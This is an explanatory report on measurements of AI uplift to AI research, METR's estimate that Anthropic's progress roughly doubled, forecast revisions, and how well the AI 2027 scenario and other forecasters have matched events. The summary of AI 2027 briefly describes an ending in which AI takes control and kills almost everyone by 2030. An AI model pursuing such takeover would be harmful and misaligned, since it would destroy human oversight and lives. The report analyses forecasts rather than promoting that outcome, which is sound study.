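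## Measurements of how much AI speeds up research

If AI can rapidly automate any kind of research, the effect should appear first in AI research, because most of it happens on computers and doesn't have to wait for biological processes such as cell division. Researchers have looked for this effect in controlled trials of programmers, surveys of AI companies' staff and the rate at which one company's models improve. The results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because AI has improved and partly because the studies measure different things.

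### Randomised trials of programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Every programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people could not explain the result.

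The work took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84x. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% (1.32x), and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20% (1.25x). Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would save almost 40% of the time.

The slowdown is weak evidence about later AI, because there were only 16 programmers, they knew their own code extremely well, and the models are now far out of date. The gap between how fast the programmers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is more useful, because much of the later evidence about uplift consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

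METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported the new data in February (METR, 2026). Programmers from the first trial finished 18% sooner with AI, a speedup of about 1.2x. Newly recruited programmers finished 4% sooner, a speedup of 1.04x. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI doesn't help with half of a programmer's tasks and triples the speed of the other half, which would take just as long without AI. AI then speeds up the work as a whole by 1.5x, but the trial will find no effect if the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with. This problem gets worse as AI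 gets better, so the most reliable method of measuring uplift has become harder to use.

### What staff say about their own speed

AI companies ask their employees instead. The figures from Anthropic's staff don't form a consistent series, but each is higher than the last:

| Date | Model | Reported uplift | How the answers were combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.25x | Median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool |
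| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2x | Median among heavy users (the mean was above 3x) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4x | Geometric mean |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | About 12x | Average of informal polls |

Anthropic published the first three figures, and METR reported the last. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, staff answered the October polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

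Some of the rise comes from using a different type of average. If five people report uplifts of 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 12x, the median is 2x, the geometric mean is 2.6x and the ordinary mean is 3.9x. The choice of respondents probably made the rise look smaller. Heavy users of a coding tool are likely to gain more from it than their colleagues, so a broader sample in September 2025 might have given a figure below 1.25x.

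That first figure is also the speedup that programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed they were getting from AI while it was slowing them down. They overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's 4x to 2.7x, though nobody knows whether the error has changed since then. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers are badly calibrated.

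In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), whose model of research automation appeared earlier, gives an example of how the exaggeration can arise. He recalls writing a review in eight hours that would have taken a full working week without AI. He might be tempted to report that fivefold speed-up if someone asked, but it came from one burst of work. He also suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would not say they are 1,100% more productive, although the two claims are the same.

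People may give more sober answers when asked what they would give up for AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. He converts each answer into an uplift of about 1.3x. By the same conversion, an uplift of 7x would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

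Research speed rises roughly with the square root of team size, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Losing 40% of a team would therefore slow research by a factor of about 1.3 (1/√0.6), and a sevenfold speed-up would require 49 times as many people. Tadepalli's comparison is unfair in one respect, because the OpenAI researchers were comparing new AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, whereas Anthropic's staff were presumably comparing AI with no AI. The 1.3x therefore leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed.

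### From faster coding to faster research

Even an accurate measurement of coding speed would not show how much faster research goes. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Much of the extra code may be longer than necessary, or serve purposes that nobody would have bothered with before.

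Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match, so users apparently valued the additional software less than the old. These findings concern ordinary software, and a research lab might waste less of its extra code. But a lab also has steps that coding cannot speed up, such as choosing the experiment, waiting for a training run and deciding what the result means.

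*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested some of these steps on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, a serious weakness in a system meant to check its own research.

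AI appears to do better on tasks with checkable answers than on Epoch AI's tasks, which a person had to judge. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on verifiable tasks. AI labs do plenty of both kinds of work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress to double. Progress comes from better software and more computing power for training. If each contributes half of normal progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

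Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays on trend, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes a software speed-up of 2x to 3x, which requires labour to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so she guesses that sustaining the doubled pace now requires labour to be about 10 times as productive.

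The same arithmetic implies that most of the measured labour uplifts would speed up overall progress only slightly. Tadepalli calculates that a labour uplift of 1.3x would raise the overall pace by only about 10–12%, and the 2026 follow-up trial would imply an even smaller increase. If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, either the trials and OpenAI's survey have missed most of the effect at the leading company, or AI is helping in ways they don't measure.

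### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Few people expected a doubling. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought earlier in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI.)

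METR then studied the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it did not try the unreleased models itself.

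The public part of the calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 times, before the newest internal models were added.

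That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results are understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

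The estimated speed-up is a ratio of two slopes, so it is sensitive to the slower, earlier one. The later trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20 points a year, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of only 1.45x. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no change of slope.

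METR's overall estimate is a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and is based on more than this index. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. The 80% share that METR attributes to AI is a subjective guess. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

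Readers cannot check the most important inference, that AI caused the faster pace. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said METR's evidence could help other AI developers speed up. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

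Evidence from inside the company gives the figure some support. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below a factor of 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, all of this evidence comes from one company's data, so it is not a second measurement.

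It isn't clear whether Anthropic would benefit more from reporting a high figure or a low one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving faster. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down, and a high figure makes that position awkward.

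### The forecast revision of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. The 1.7x speed-up that it attributed to AI is close to what one gets by taking 80% of the excess in the benchmark estimate, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The same arithmetic gives very different answers elsewhere in METR's range:

| Overall speed-up | If AI causes 50% of the excess | If AI causes 80% |
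|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.2x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a research speedup of 1.7x or more less than a 4% chance in his August model, and had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland's views changed especially sharply, since his August median for the less demanding Automated Coder had been January 2030.

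Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach the new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
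| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Staff reports, Anthropic's automation figures and METR's estimate all describe the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An error in how employees perceive AI could affect more than one of them. But the straight-line method doesn't depend on the 80% share, because it assumes only that the recent pace continues, without further acceleration from automation. Someone who accepts that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, and who shares the group's view of how much research taste is needed, should therefore expect an earlier date, whatever caused the speedup.

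The first method depends most on METR's rough judgement of a 1.7x speed-up, which it treats as a known fact. The forecasters ran their model many times and discarded every run that didn't match that figure. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They called their analysis of what had gone wrong in the model highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

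A forecaster who allows for error in METR's estimate should move less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would have reported a result like this with a 60% chance if AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7x, and with a 10% chance if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real becomes

0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

A starting probability of 15% rises to about 51%. The group knew that the model behind the 4% figure was incomplete, so a higher starting point is reasonable. But with numbers like these, METR's estimate justifies a large change in the forecast without making a 2027 date more likely than not. The case for a forecast above 50% depends on the other evidence and on how much one trusts the people who saw what Anthropic redacted.

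### Other explanations for the faster pace

One rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a technique that had already sped up OpenAI's progress. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress showed no such change then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI coding agents, which were too weak at the time, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either.

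Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. It found strong evidence that three of four measures of capability had accelerated by April 2026, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Anthropic's progress also seems to have been roughly steady since the change, though the data are sparse. If AI's help were growing as fast as the staff polls suggest, one might expect progress to keep accelerating, unless new ideas were getting harder to find at a similar rate. METR partly agrees, since it thinks AI was not the whole cause in late 2025. But it claims AI had become the main cause by October 2026, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that change.

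Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now puts more weight on the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so he thinks experiment compute has very likely grown faster than trend. In a model by Greenblatt, having twice the trend level of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

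Multiplying this by the 1.12x that Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey gives about 1.4x. That matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below the 1.9x for Anthropic. His account therefore needs another cause, such as late adoption of reasoning training, or more help from AI than OpenAI's survey implies.

He also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks. Many people had assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead because they had stronger internal models. If AI assistance decided which company leads, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because following is easier than leading and Google has enormous computing resources.

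### What follows if the estimate is right

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of Forethought accepts most of METR's account but draws a more cautious conclusion than the AI Futures Project. He treats the estimate as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Progress at Anthropic has sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that more labour hardly helps. This evidence doesn't test the milder view that a shortage of computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

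Tadepalli makes a related objection to the group's forecast for AI that surpasses experts at everything. Many people with long timelines already expect AI to automate AI research fairly soon, but they doubt it would then quickly master other fields, where data are harder to collect and success is harder to define. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a single AI company, so its estimate gives them little reason to change their minds about medicine, management or running a factory.

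## How detailed scenarios of rapid progress compared with events

A scenario is a dated story about what AI will be able to do, what companies will earn and how governments will respond. It covers far more than METR's study of Anthropic, which measured one quantity at one company. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland says they wrote it because many people were saying that AI might take over, but hardly anyone was working out in detail what that would look like.

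### What the scenario predicted

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. The authors express the speed-up as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At 1.5x, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Overall progress, which also depends on computing power, speeds up less.

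| Date in the scenario | Event | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI handles well-specified coding problems | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | AI almost matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3x |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4x |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute | 10x |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers | 25x |
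| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | – |
| End of 2028 | AI-run factories make a million robots a month | – |

The robot build-up starts in special economic zones in the United States and China, where governments waive most regulation. AI directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, converts existing factories to make robots, and uses most of the new capacity to build more capacity. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the other, people slow AI development and stay in control.

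Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that it depends on AI accelerating its own development, and the authors thought progress could be up to five times faster or slower than they described. Almost all the predictions graded so far are about the period up to the end of 2026.

### Why the story is faster than its authors expected

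The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal (most likely) year for AGI. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The mode and median differ when a forecast has a long late tail. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 49% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, and the chance that AGI arrives after 2027 is 80%.

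The blogger and co-author Scott Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that progress would be at least that fast. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and because it was still the year he thought most likely.

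Writing the story one period at a time, each time asking what would plausibly come next, may have made it even faster. In the earlier example of a chain of four steps, each step's length follows an exponential distribution with a median of one year. The most likely moment for a step to end is right at its start, because at every later moment it may already have ended. A writer who always chose the most likely length for each step would therefore finish the whole chain immediately, even though the most likely length of the whole chain is about 4.3 years.

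So the authors' actual forecasts could still be right even if events run slower than the scenario. They first explained this in a footnote, which many readers missed, and moved the explanation to the front page in November 2025.

### How a pace becomes a date

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. It estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so they were taking roughly one and a half times as long as the scenario predicted.

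To turn a pace into a date, the group stretches the scenario's calendar from its starting point in April 2025:

actual date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

The group counts coding as automated at the start of 2027 in the scenario, 21 months after publication. At a pace of 75%, those 21 months become 28, which gives August 2027. Other paces give these dates:

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
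|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

This assumes that the pace stays the same, but the group expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. When it allowed for this in the AI Futures Model, the 65% pace gave mid-2028 for automated coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

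The 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averaged predictions of the same kind and then averaged across the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight would average about 53%.

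The group prefers categories because computing power is an input, and the group is much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of it. That is a good reason, but the choice shifts the forecast for automated coding by 11 months, from May 2027 at a pace of 84% to April 2028 at a pace of 58%.

### Hits and misses

These are some of the predictions that the authors have checked:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
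|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% in mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | 4 × 10²⁷ operations in late 2025 | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
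| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Best Chinese models' distance behind the leader | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its leading AI projects | From mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The SWE-bench miss was larger than it looks, because the best score was already 72% at the time of the prediction. It then rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, still below the predicted 85%. Forecasters in a separate survey made a similar mistake, expecting 88% by then.

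The scenario's most impressive correct forecast is revenue, because customers' spending is harder to inflate than a benchmark score. In the same survey, forecasters predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. Company valuations were lower than the scenario predicted at first but had roughly caught up by spring 2026.

The grade for the time horizon prediction depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. The originally published graph contained an error, which titotal had pointed out, and rose faster than the underlying model did. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The model run is the better test of the reasoning behind the forecast, but the public saw the faulty graph, and a reader who judged the forecast by that graph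 would be right to call it too fast.

The corrected curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The benchmark-based estimate that Ramez Naam quoted for September was 26.7 hours. The horizon would have to double more than twice in the last few months of the year to match the curve, and METR's tasks are too short to show whether it does.

Research uplift had the lowest pace, at 17%, more because it started from a lower level than because it grew slowly. The authors now think AI was helping researchers less in April 2025 than they believed at the time, and that by the end of the year it had only just reached the level they had originally assumed for April. Uplift had therefore barely advanced along the scenario's timeline, even though it had been rising about as fast as they expected. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's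 study that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

The chapter on China was the clearest failure because it wrongly predicted what the Chinese government would do, though it predicted Chinese technology fairly well. In the scenario, the government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, brings almost half of the country's AI computing power under one collective, and sends over 80% of new chips to a site beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. In August, the AI Futures Project reasoned that it would probably have heard if anything like this had happened. It still considered the scenario's estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, 12%, reasonable.

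They say their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, but they think AI has become a much more prominent issue and that they may have chosen the wrong survey.

### Why the August grade was higher

By August 2026, the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%, partly because the group was grading a different set of predictions. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It had also begun to grade companies' internal research uplift separately from the uplift that public models provide. The earlier and later estimates are therefore not directly comparable, and the rise doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up.

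Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it is a poor way to judge the forecasters because it removes their early mistakes and successes from the record.

Kokotajlo also uses the grade as a forecasting method. He noted that a 75% pace gives roughly the same date for automated coding as his three other methods, so he moved his forecast one month earlier. This agreement is weak support for the forecast because the grade corrects the scenario's speed but keeps its assumption about how much progress is needed before AI can automate coding.

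### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors' medians moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

From December 2025 on, the dates are for the Automated Coder, a somewhat less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, so the table understates how much Lifland's forecast lengthened in 2025. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast published with the scenario, had predicted from the start that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought.

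The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the lengthening as proof that the forecast had never rested on sound analysis. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That fairly described Kokotajlo's view in late 2025, when he expected automated coding in late 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. But within nine months he had moved his date for automated coding two years earlier, so his change of mind was a poor argument against short timelines.

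Movement alone doesn't discredit a forecaster. If forecasters could predict the direction of their next revision, they should already have made it, so a good forecast should move both ways over time. The size of the movements is more informative. Take a yes-or-no question to which a forecaster initially gives a probability p. If the forecaster is well calibrated and updates correctly, the squares of all the later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up on average to

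p × (1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected total of squared changes is 0.25. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 20% and then to 70% has already reached 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 before the question resolves. That can happen to anyone once, but a forecaster who does it on most questions is overreacting to news.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave automated coding a 50% chance of arriving by late 2029. By August 2026, he gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. His probability that it would arrive by roughly the end of the decade therefore rose by about 40 percentage points in eight months. The square of that change is 0.16, which is large but within the normal total for squared changes in a forecast, and we can't tell from one question whether he overreacts.

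Forecast timelines lengthened in 2025 largely because a new model replaced the old one. Time horizons, the main indicator, had not fallen behind the old model's central path. The original model was weak, because changing the equations moved the forecast date by years even though progress was on course.

The shortening of timelines in early 2026 had more to do with events. Time horizons kept growing fast, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. It argued that if nobody at those companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers expecting it must be slight evidence in its favour. The logic is sound, but the evidence is weak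 because people who expect rapid AI progress are more likely to choose to work at those companies.

The authors were therefore right to revise their forecasts, but readers should treat each median they have published as provisional, because changes to the model have moved the dates about as much as new evidence about AI has.

### What outside graders found

The authors graded themselves, although they published their figures and were strict about uplift. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check of the mid-2025 predictions, was more favourable. It put progress about one month behind the scenario and considered every prediction for August essentially fulfilled by the end of September. Events therefore took six months to cover five months of the scenario, or about 83% of its pace. Counting every prediction as fulfilled is generous, given the SWE-bench score, and the check notes that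 these were the easiest predictions to verify.

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In spring 2026, its creator rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. He summarises this as 51% confirmed, ahead or on track, but the figure depends heavily on which predictions are counted. It rises to 61% if those not yet testable are excluded, and to 87% if the emerging ones are excluded as well.

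He also noticed that predictions about risks were coming true earlier than predictions about capabilities. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before a model in the scenario has comparable hacking skills. But finding vulnerabilities is itself a capability, so the pattern may only mean that AI was improving faster at hacking than on the benchmarks the authors had picked.

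In *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. One of his central predictions was that computing power and better algorithms would each add about half an order of magnitude to effective compute every year, for a combined tenfold increase. Nathan Delisle audited this prediction after one year and found it roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, equivalent to six months of progress at the predicted rate.

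A scorecard from mid-2026 sorted eight of Aschenbrenner's claims into four groups:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026; effective compute grows as predicted; investment heads towards a trillion dollars |
| Wrong | Open-source AI fades, giving the United States a lasting advantage |
| Open | AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027; the US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
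| Too early | Intelligence explosion; superintelligence |

The assessment of knowledge work relies mainly on benchmark scores and seems too favorable, because models later fell far short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Aschenbrenner's forecast of investment is the clearest success, with investment growing even faster than he expected.

The one "wrong" verdict, on Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source AI would fade, depends on how broadly one reads it. Chinese open-weight models were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, so open-source AI hadn't faded. But the most capable models were still proprietary, so a narrower version of the claim would have been correct. The grader chose the broad reading because Aschenbrenner's advice to keep algorithms and models secret, so that rivals can't catch up, depends on it. The grader said he would reconsider the verdict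 if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models.

None of these grades came from a neutral panel. The scorecard's creator runs a website devoted to it and had an AI model do much of the research, and the tracker's creator also uses AI agents to collect evidence. The grades also lack a baseline. The 65% pace would be more informative if someone had written an equally detailed scenario of slow progress in April 2025 and graded it the same way.

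### Predictions about robots and factories

Nobody can yet test the second half of *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence builds an industrial economy. The scenario has factories making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible by the end of 2030, so the scenario reaches a higher rate two years earlier. However, the scenario doesn't specify humanoids, and Denain and Rivière count about four million robots a month already being made worldwide, including drones and robot vacuum cleaners. Graders will have to decide which machines count before they can score the prediction.

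The pace multiplier can't give a corrected date for producing a million robots a month. At 75%, the formula moves that date from the end of 2028 to spring 2030, but the group estimated the pace from measures such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. A delay in AI research doesn't indicate how long it takes to convert a car plant or expand the supply of gear units.

The scenario also does not independently confirm the industrial-explosion models, because its authors refer readers to Forethought's work on the subject and say they basically agree with it. They say that a robot economy cut off from the rest of the world would double in about a year, or faster with trade. They support this partly by noting that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

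The scenario's physical prediction closest to being tested is that AI will draw a peak of 38 gigawatts worldwide in 2026, which analysts can check once they have figures for the year. A match would show how fast people can build data centres, but it would not test the scenario's predictions about robot factories, which depend on a superintelligence to design the machines and direct the work.

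## How well bullish and sceptical forecasters were calibrated

The grades for *AI 2027* lack a baseline, which surveys can provide by asking people with short and long timelines the same questions. These surveys can reveal bias as well as poor calibration. Forecasters are biased if their errors tend to fall on one side, for instance if AI keeps exceeding their median forecast. Their ranges may still contain most outcomes if they are wide, whereas very narrow ranges will miss most outcomes even without bias.

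### A bullish group's forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counts 421 forecasters. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, seventeen years earlier than the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

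| Question | Level at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
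| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was accurate, but it came mostly from people who had already seen a large jump in scores. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and about two-thirds of the respondents answered afterwards. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 24% already exceeded the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement.

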